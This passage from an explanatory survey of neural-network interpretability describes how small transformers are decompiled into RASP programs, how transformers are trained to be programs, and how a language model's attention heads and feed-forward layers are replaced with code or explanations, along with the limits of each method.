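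A proof also needs an exact statement of what the program should do, which takes one line for addition. The toy Pong tree required a claim about where the ball goes and the complete rules of the game. For a program that gives medical advice, someone would have to define harmful advice precisely enough for a theorem prover, and a proof based on a poor definition would guarantee the wrong thing.

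## Decompiling small transformers into programs

Michaud and colleagues left applying MIPS to transformers as a next step. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a white-box method that turns small transformers into programs. Unlike MIPS, this method doesn't have to work out what the network's memory contains, because a transformer can access all of its earlier inputs.

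### Transformers and RASP

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, such as letters, numbers or pieces of words. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, which starts as the sum of one list for the token and one for the position. Each layer then adds to that list in two ways:

- *Attention.* An attention head scores the current position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted average of the information at those positions.
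- *A per-position layer.* A small ordinary network transforms the list at each position separately.

After the last layer, the transformer scores every possible next token.

RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Researchers have mostly used RASP to show what a transformer could compute, by writing a program and arguing that some set of weights would implement it. This left open whether trained transformers work like short RASP programs.

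Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP. A program starts with two variables, "token" and "pos", which record the token and its position as lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. "Select" scores earlier positions, and "aggregate" averages a variable using those scores. An element-wise operation applies a function at each position, and "project" turns a variable into scores for the next token.

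The program for finding the most frequent letter in a string needs only three lines. With the notation simplified, they are:

```
a1 = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
scores = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

For the string "b a b" between a start marker and a separator, the first line averages five tokens, so b gets 0.4 and a gets 0.2. The second line uses these shares as scores and leaves out the markers. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the answer is b.

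### An exact translation that is far too long

The translation into D-RASP relies on multiplying out the attention scores. Let E be the matrix that turns a token into its list of numbers and P the matrix that does the same for a position. In the first layer, the score that position i gives to position s is

(E·token_i + P·pos_i)ᵀ · QᵀK · (E·token_s + P·pos_s),

where Q and K are learned matrices. This is a sum of four terms, one for each pairing of token or position at i with token or position at s. The token–token term is

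token_iᵀ · (EᵀQᵀKE) · token_s.

The matrix in brackets is a table with one row and one column per token. The entry in row "3" and column "7" is how strongly a 3 attends to an earlier 7. The network's internal coordinates, which have no obvious meaning, cancel out, so the program's length doesn't depend on how many numbers the network keeps at each position.

Layer normalization, a rescaling step that transformers apply before each attention or per-position layer, prevents this expansion. It subtracts a list's average from each number and divides by the standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). Because the divisor depends on the whole list, the result isn't a sum of contributions from token and position. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant. With a constant of 1, (1, 3) still becomes (−1, 1), but (10, 30) becomes (−10, 10), so the replacement works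 only if the network doesn't rely on the changing divisor. If the constant version gives exactly the same results, the D-RASP program provably computes the same function as the transformer.

The program grows quickly with depth because it needs a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. Each head produces a new version of every existing variable, so a layer with four heads turns 2 variables into 10. If the per-position layer that follows has a separate function for each variable, the total doubles to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number by ten again, so a four-layer network has 20,000 variables. The number of lines grows even faster, because each head needs a "select" line for every pair of variables. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, so its four heads need 4 × 2,000² = 16 million "select" lines. The full program has 16,201,616 lines,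 compared with 56 for a one-layer network with four heads.

### Cutting the program down

Most of these lines contribute little or nothing to the answer. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues intervene in the network and measure how its output changes:

1. Put a gate on every connection between components. A closed gate replaces whatever the connection carries with a constant that is the same for every input. Train the gates and constants to keep the output close to the original network's while leaving as few gates open as possible. Train the constants for layer normalization at the same time.
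2. Split the remaining connections into separate paths and prune again. Where possible, replace each per-position layer with functions that read one variable each.
3. Multiply out the attention scores and prune the pairs of variables.
4. Try to replace each remaining table or function with one from a library, such as "the same token", "the position just before" or "keep only the largest value". Accept the replacement if the program still matches the network well enough.
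5. Push the numbers in the remaining tables towards zero and towards whole numbers.

Closing one gate in the first step removes every line whose path uses that connection, so the method never has to write out all 16 million lines. Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different penalties for open gates, then choose the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. For the most-frequent-letter task, both the 56-line and the 16,201,616-line program shrink to the three lines above.

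### Copying a string, line by line

In one task, the network reads a list of numbers without repeats, then a separator, and has to write out the list again followed by an end marker. The network has two layers with one head each. In simplified notation, the extracted program is:

```
1. s1 = select(the position just before this one)
2. a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3. s2 = select(positions where a1 equals the current token)
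4. a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
5. scores = project(a2)
6. bias = a fixed preference for the end marker
7. prediction = softmax(scores + bias)
```

Lines 1 and 2 note at each position which token came just before it. Line 3 looks for an earlier position whose note matches the current token, and line 4 fetches the token there. In other words, the program finds where the current token occurred before and looks up what followed it. Line 5 proposes that token as the next output. Here is what happens with the list 7, 3, 9:

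| Current token | Token fetched in line 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | separator | end marker |

In the first row, a special rule for markers makes the program start with the first number in the list. In the last row, the token that followed 9 is the separator, which isn't a possible answer, so the preference in line 6 determines the output.

The program also shows why the numbers must not repeat. In the list 7, 3, 9, 3, 5, the number 3 is followed once by 9 and once by 5, so line 4 would fetch an even mixture of the two. If only pairs of neighbours are unique, the extracted programs match the last two tokens instead of one. When strings could contain any repetition of two symbols, the networks failed on longer strings, and the method couldn't extract a program.

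The pattern in lines 1 to 4 is an *induction head*, which interpretability researchers had already found in language models. The library includes both "the position just before" and "the same token", but the same two patterns were also visible, though less cleanly, when Huang and colleagues skipped the library and only rounded the learned tables. This suggests that they didn't find the induction head just because the library included those patterns.

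### Which networks the method could convert

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They chose this test because of a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. If they do so because they learn such programs, the networks that generalise should be the ones that can be converted into programs.

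The method extracted programs for most of the tasks on which networks generalised, and for none of the others. At least one network generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method extracted a program for all eight. No network generalised on the other three (parity, binary addition and copying with repeats). The remaining 17 tasks were formal languages, in which the network must output every symbol that could come next. Networks generalised on 14 of these, and the method succeeded on nine of those 14.

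Binary addition, MIPS's best example, failed here because the transformer hadn't learned it. The transformer got only half the sums right, even on inputs of the training length.

Extraction failed on five languages even though a network had generalised on them. One is the language of strings without three 0s in a row. The transformer classified possible next symbols perfectly at every length tested, and a four-state automaton can do the task. But no version of the network with linear layer normalization matched the original on 90% of inputs. The method also failed on brackets nested at most three deep, although it succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. So this method does not always produce a short program, even when the task is simple and the network generalises.

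Whether a network generalised also did not reliably predict whether the method could convert it into a program. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights. When the task was to copy lists with unique pairs, all ten generalised, but the method converted seven. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none generalised, but the method converted two.

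Networks that don't generalise may be hard to convert partly because the program has to copy their erratic answers on long inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and required the program to match them only on the short ones. Three could then be converted. For the other three, making layer normalization linear still reduced the match to almost zero, so a network can do a task nearly perfectly in a way that this method can't simplify.

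### What a 90% match allows

The match rate is a strict measure of fidelity. A program matches the network on an input only if it makes the same prediction at every scored position, so one differing token in a long answer is a mismatch. If errors were independent across tokens, a program that matched the network on 90% of 70-token answers would agree with it on about 99.85% of individual tokens.

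The sorting program matches its network on only 90% of lists, which is too few for it to replace the network. It also sorts 90% of lists correctly, while the network sorts nearly all of them. The program that finds the most frequent letter does much better. It matches its network on at least 99% of inputs, and its accuracy rounds to 100%.

Some of the final programs fall below the 90% threshold. One program for the interleaved votes had a match of 92% after pruning, but using library operations reduced it to 80%. One program for counting from one number to another fell from 94% to 86%. For both tasks, a program from a different network stayed above 90%.

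The copying program reproduces 100% of strings correctly but matches the network on only 94%, although the network is more than 99% accurate in every range of lengths. The program must match the network whenever both are correct, so these figures can't all describe the same set of strings.

The programs are also less like ordinary code than the copying example suggests. Library operations replaced only 34% of the "select" tables, 30% of the "project" tables and 19% of the per-position functions. The rest are still learned, and a person has to work out what they do from pictures of the tables or from sample inputs and outputs.

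The program for brackets nested up to four deep shows how such a learned function can be understandable. Its first line averages all tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. There is always exactly one start marker, so dividing the other shares by its share gives their counts. After the start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. Opening minus closing is 1/4, which equals the start marker's share, so one bracket is still open. The function in the next line allows another opening bracket if this difference is less than four times the start marker's share, and allows the string to end if the difference is zero. Huang and colleagues inferred this rule from sample inputs. The program itself still uses a small neural network for this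 function, so anyone who wanted ordinary code would have to write the rule by hand and test it again.

### Training a transformer to be a program

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restrict the transformer from the start so that they can convert the trained model into an equivalent Python program. This is direct training rather than extraction, since no ordinary network serves as a teacher.

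One restriction gives each variable its own reserved place in the network's lists of numbers, so variables never mix. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes this as a way to make clear what each part reads and writes. The other restriction applies to the attention heads. In the finished program, each head reads particular variables and uses a yes-or-no rule to decide which positions match. The per-position layers become lookup tables.

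Gradient descent can't directly make discrete choices, such as which variable a head reads, so the network starts with mixtures. A head might begin by reading 60% of one variable and 40% of another, and training gradually forces the mixture down to a single variable. The same problem arises in soft decision trees when hard tests replace their probabilities.

The restrictions can greatly reduce accuracy. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such networks on nine tasks, with 48 architectures and five random starts for each. The table shows the model selected as best for each of six tasks.

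| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reversing a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Nested brackets of two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Part of the loss comes from replacing mixtures with choices. Partway through one training run, a network solved 90.50% of addition problems, but the program extracted from it at that point solved only 14.16%. Friedman and colleagues also report that, for many tasks, they could write a perfect program in their restricted form but training didn't find it. Search was also the main weakness of several tree and program learners in earlier sections. With better training examples and settings, Lee and colleagues raised the share of correct answers to 76.30% for addition and 84.22% for addition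 with hints.

The code helped Lee and colleagues find a fault that random testing had missed. One program labels each number in a list with how often it occurs. It was right on every list in a random test set, but a solver found that it answers six for a list of seven 4s. The code counts to seven correctly, but the program couldn't output seven as a label because no training example had that answer. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained models gave the right answer for all 335,922 lists of up to seven values drawn from six symbols.

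Some errors were harder to fix, even though the code was readable. In the frequency-ranking program, one line correctly counts four 4s in the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. The program then multiplies that count by a learned weight for each possible answer and adds the results to many other scores. For second place, this lowers the score of the correct answer, 3, by 8.6 points and the score of 4 by only 1.4, so the program puts 4 in second place as well as first. A reader can follow each step but can't tell why the weights have these values.

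### Several descriptions of one network

More than one program can match the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival descriptions of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed the XOR of two inputs.

A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". To test whether it uses the first method, you can look for units that hold the intermediate result "a or b". You then run the network on a = 0, b = 0, but give those units the activity they have when a = 1, b = 0. If the network uses the first method, its output should change from false to true. The method passes the test if every such swap has the predicted effect.

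Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms in this way, and both got perfect scores in the same network, each in several places. They also started from parts of the network and found that many different parts could compute XOR alone, each with more than one consistent interpretation. The results show that even a perfect score on these causal tests doesn't single out one algorithm, though larger networks might be less ambiguous.

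Different networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy is almost no help in identifying which algorithm a network uses. The networks' internal activity did distinguish the algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

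Huang and colleagues found their programs fairly stable. Ten networks trained from different starting weights to find the most frequent letter all yielded the same program, even though the pruned networks had seven different structures. Seven networks that copied lists without repeats yielded three programs. When they pruned each of 21 networks with different penalties, 10 gave the same program every time.

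One network, trained to copy lists with unique pairs, yielded two different programs at two points in its training. The earlier program compares the current token and the previous one separately, then adds up the scores. The later one combines three tokens into a single variable with thousands of possible values. The network was almost perfect both times, but the earlier program is simpler and matches it on 99% of inputs, compared with 91% for the later one.

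Someone who wants to replace the network can use the earlier program, even though the network later changed its method, because the network will no longer run. If two programs give the same output on every input, the choice can depend on which is shorter or easier to verify. Someone who wants to explain or edit the trained network needs to know which method it uses now, because changing a step the network doesn't rely on may have no effect or an unexpected one.

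When an extracted program is meant to replace the transformer, the choice between programs still matters if they match it imperfectly, because they can then give different outputs for the same input. Anyone can check which output is right for copying or sorting, but many tasks people give to language models have no easy check, and the extracted programs alone wouldn't be enough to show which one is right.

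## Replacing a language model's attention heads with Python functions

Huang and colleagues convert a whole transformer, but only a small one trained on a single task. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replace only attention heads, in language models trained on ordinary text. They had a Python function written for every head in four models, then ran the models with some of these functions in place of the heads' own calculations.

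### What the functions replace

An attention head's output at position i is the weighted average

output_i = Σ A_is × v_s,

where the sum runs over the positions s that it can read. The weight A_is is how strongly position i attends to position s, and the value v_s is the information that the head fetches from s, a list of numbers that a learned matrix computes from the network's internal state there.

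A function takes the text and returns the whole table of attention weights A. The values, the per-position layers, any heads that keep their own weights, and the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back all stay neural.

The functions replace only a small part of GPT-2-small, the oldest text-generating model in the study. The model has about 124 million parameters, of which about 14 million are in the matrices that produce the attention weights of its 144 heads, so functions for a quarter of the heads make about 3% of the model's parameters unnecessary.

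The functions also have less information to use than the heads. A head in a late layer computes its attention weights from the earlier layers' processing of the text, while a function computes them from the text alone.

### How a language model writes them

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on stories from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple texts, and record each head's table of weights.
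2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them in a prompt, together with the tokens they connect. In a 40-token text, a head that can look both ways has 1,600 weights, so the list would have 40 entries.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, for Python functions that produce the table from the text alone.
4. Run each function and measure how far its weights are from the real ones. A function that crashes gets the worst possible score.
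5. Show Claude the texts on which the best function did best and worst, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version does better on new texts.
6. For each head, try every function written for any head in the same model, and use the one that fits best.

The last step made a consistent difference, because a function written for one head often fitted a second head better than the function written for that second head.

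The final library has 1,664 functions, one for each attention head in BERT (144), GPT-2 (144), TinyLlama (704) and Llama-3B (672). Hayes and colleagues generated fewer than 4,000 candidates to get them, for about $150 in total, or nine cents per head.

Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, an earlier project page, give some short examples. One function makes each token attend to the next token. Another does this, in simplified notation:

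```
for each position i:
    if there is punctuation after i:
        spread the attention evenly over those marks
    otherwise:
        attend to i itself
```

In "Stop, he said.", the word "Stop" would give half its attention to the comma and half to the full stop. Both functions look ahead in the text, which BERT can do but the other three models can't.

A third function connects each word to the words that depend on it grammatically. You can find a mistake in it by reading the code. It uses each word's number in the sentence as its position in the table, but language models split rare words into several tokens, so every connection after the first split word is in the wrong place. The function also calls a grammar parser from a standard library. Such parsers are often neural networks, so the readable code may depend on another unreadable model.

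### Measuring the overlap

To compare a function's table Â with the real table A, Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ min(A_is, Â_is) / Σ max(A_is, Â_is),

where both sums run over every cell. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first can only attend to itself, and the second gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to itself. The function says that every token attends to the first:

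| | Real weights | Function's weights | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 to token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 1 to token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 to token 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Token 2 to token 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sum | | | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The IoU is 1.7/2.3 = 74%. The function puts 1.7 of the 2 units of attention, or 85%, in the right place, so IoU is stricter than the share of attention placed correctly. An IoU of 69% corresponds to about 82% of the attention placed correctly, and an IoU of 79% to about 88%.

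With the best function for each head, the average IoU was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT's heads were harder to match. Hayes and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's tokens can attend to tokens both before and after them, which allows more complicated patterns.

The averages hide a wide spread, since a substantial fraction of heads have an IoU below 40%.

A high IoU can be misleading too. Many of the best functions always attend to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues say some heads in Llama-3B usually do this but occasionally do something else. If a head attends to the first token at 95 of 100 positions and looks up an earlier name at the other five, a function that always attends to the first token has an IoU of 95/105, or about 90%. Yet it misses every lookup, and the lookups may be all that the head contributes.

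### Running the model with functions in place

For this reason, the more important test is whether the model still works. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in order of IoU, starting with the best match, and measured the model's perplexity. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i).

A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better.

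Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 14%. The test used TinyStories, the same collection the functions came from, so it doesn't show how much perplexity would rise on more difficult text.

Functions with a higher IoU raised perplexity less, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model. However, that correlation covers good and bad matches together, so it doesn't show that IoU predicts which high-scoring functions are harmless.

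They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations and similar topics. Scores did not fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30 to 40% of the heads.

### Heads that do little

A model might also keep working because the replaced heads contributed little to its output. Deleting them would then do about as little harm as replacing them with functions, so a good score would be no evidence that the functions are right.

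Hayes and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Many of the functions with a high IoU are simple, and some models' question-answering scores improved slightly after the first replacements, which the researchers say may resemble the effect of pruning.

The Python functions did far better than a fixed pattern based only on position. Using the fixed pattern in 5% of TinyLlama's heads (about 35) raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. But a wrong pattern can be much worse than no head at all, because it feeds unwanted information into every later layer, so comparing the functions with deleted heads is fairer.

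Idle heads are common in language models. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful to it. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), models learn to put the excess weight on early tokens, especially the marker that opens the text. If the value vectors at those tokens are close to zero, so is the head's output. A function that attends to the first token can match such a head almost perfectly, so replacing the best-matched heads first probably means replacing many idle heads first.

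Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how many heads are idle in 14 models. They switched off the heads that looked least active on each input and checked accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. On average, they could switch off just over 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. For Llama-3.2-3B, which Hayes and colleagues also used, the figure was about 8%. That is well below 30 to 40%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 8% allows a loss of only 1% on one exam, while the 30 to 40% comes from six other sets of questions and allows any loss that Hayes and colleagues didn't consider significant.

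A head that attends to the first token isn't necessarily idle. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads by this criterion alone, they could switch off fewer than 5% on average. The size of a head's output was a better guide in most models.

### A stronger control

A function is supposed to capture how a head's attention depends on the text, so the natural test is to compare it with the head's average attention weights over many texts, used unchanged for every input. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) had already tried such averages in BERT and two related models in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* Replacing half of the heads with their averages made little or no difference in almost all cases.

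The table shows the results of replacing every attention head in RoBERTa-base, one of the three kinds of model. A perfect score is 1 on every measure.

| Task | Original heads | Average patterns | All heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Finding names in a text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
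| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

For finding names, average attention patterns kept almost all of the performance that was lost with deletion. A function could therefore do much better than deletion without capturing anything about how a head responds to particular words. Hayes and colleagues didn't compare their functions with average patterns, so it isn't clear how much the functions benefit from using the text.

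The result may not apply directly here. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which could partly make up for the damage, while Hayes and colleagues left the rest of the model unchanged. Models that originally performed better also lost more when they used average attention patterns.

### Values and feed-forward layers

Replacing more of a language model would also require code for the information that the heads retrieve. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for the outputs of GPT-2-small's heads. They first used an auxiliary network to break each output into features, which are recurring patterns of activity. Under a typical rule, a feature is active if the current word is "then" and "If" came earlier.

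About 100 rules of this kind described most features well, but the fit was worse in later layers. Many features also had exceptions. For example, one rule might promote "English" after a Canadian city and the word "speaks", while another suppresses it if the city is Montreal. People who look only at texts where a feature is active would easily miss the second rule.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether their rules predict when a feature is active, but did not run the model using them. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all, leaving out the cases in between.

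In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one of the feed-forward layers (the per-position layers between rounds of attention) in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, and ran the modified model. To build the replacement, they trained a wider network of 32,768 units, only 32 of them active at a time, to imitate the layer. A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each unit, and another, Llama 3 8B, read the explanations and the text and predicted how active each unit would be.

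When these predictions replaced all the units, the model did about as badly as when the layer's output was set to zero. It was no better than a version of Pythia that had seen 10 to 15% of the training data. Part of the loss came from the wider network, which on its own reduced the model's performance to the level it had reached about 25% of the way through training.

The explanations were too vague about when a unit should be inactive. The predictions wrongly switched on around 20% of the inactive units, or more than 6,500. Even a 1% error rate would have switched on about 330, ten times as many as should be active. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to remove most of these errors, but this also switched off many units that should have been active.

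Much of what feed-forward layers contain is hard to write as code, even though code may be more precise than one-sentence explanations. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2-small as a short routing program with 27 named units, which determines how the layer processes each token. The knowledge it routes is spread over about 3,040 other units that nobody can yet interpret.
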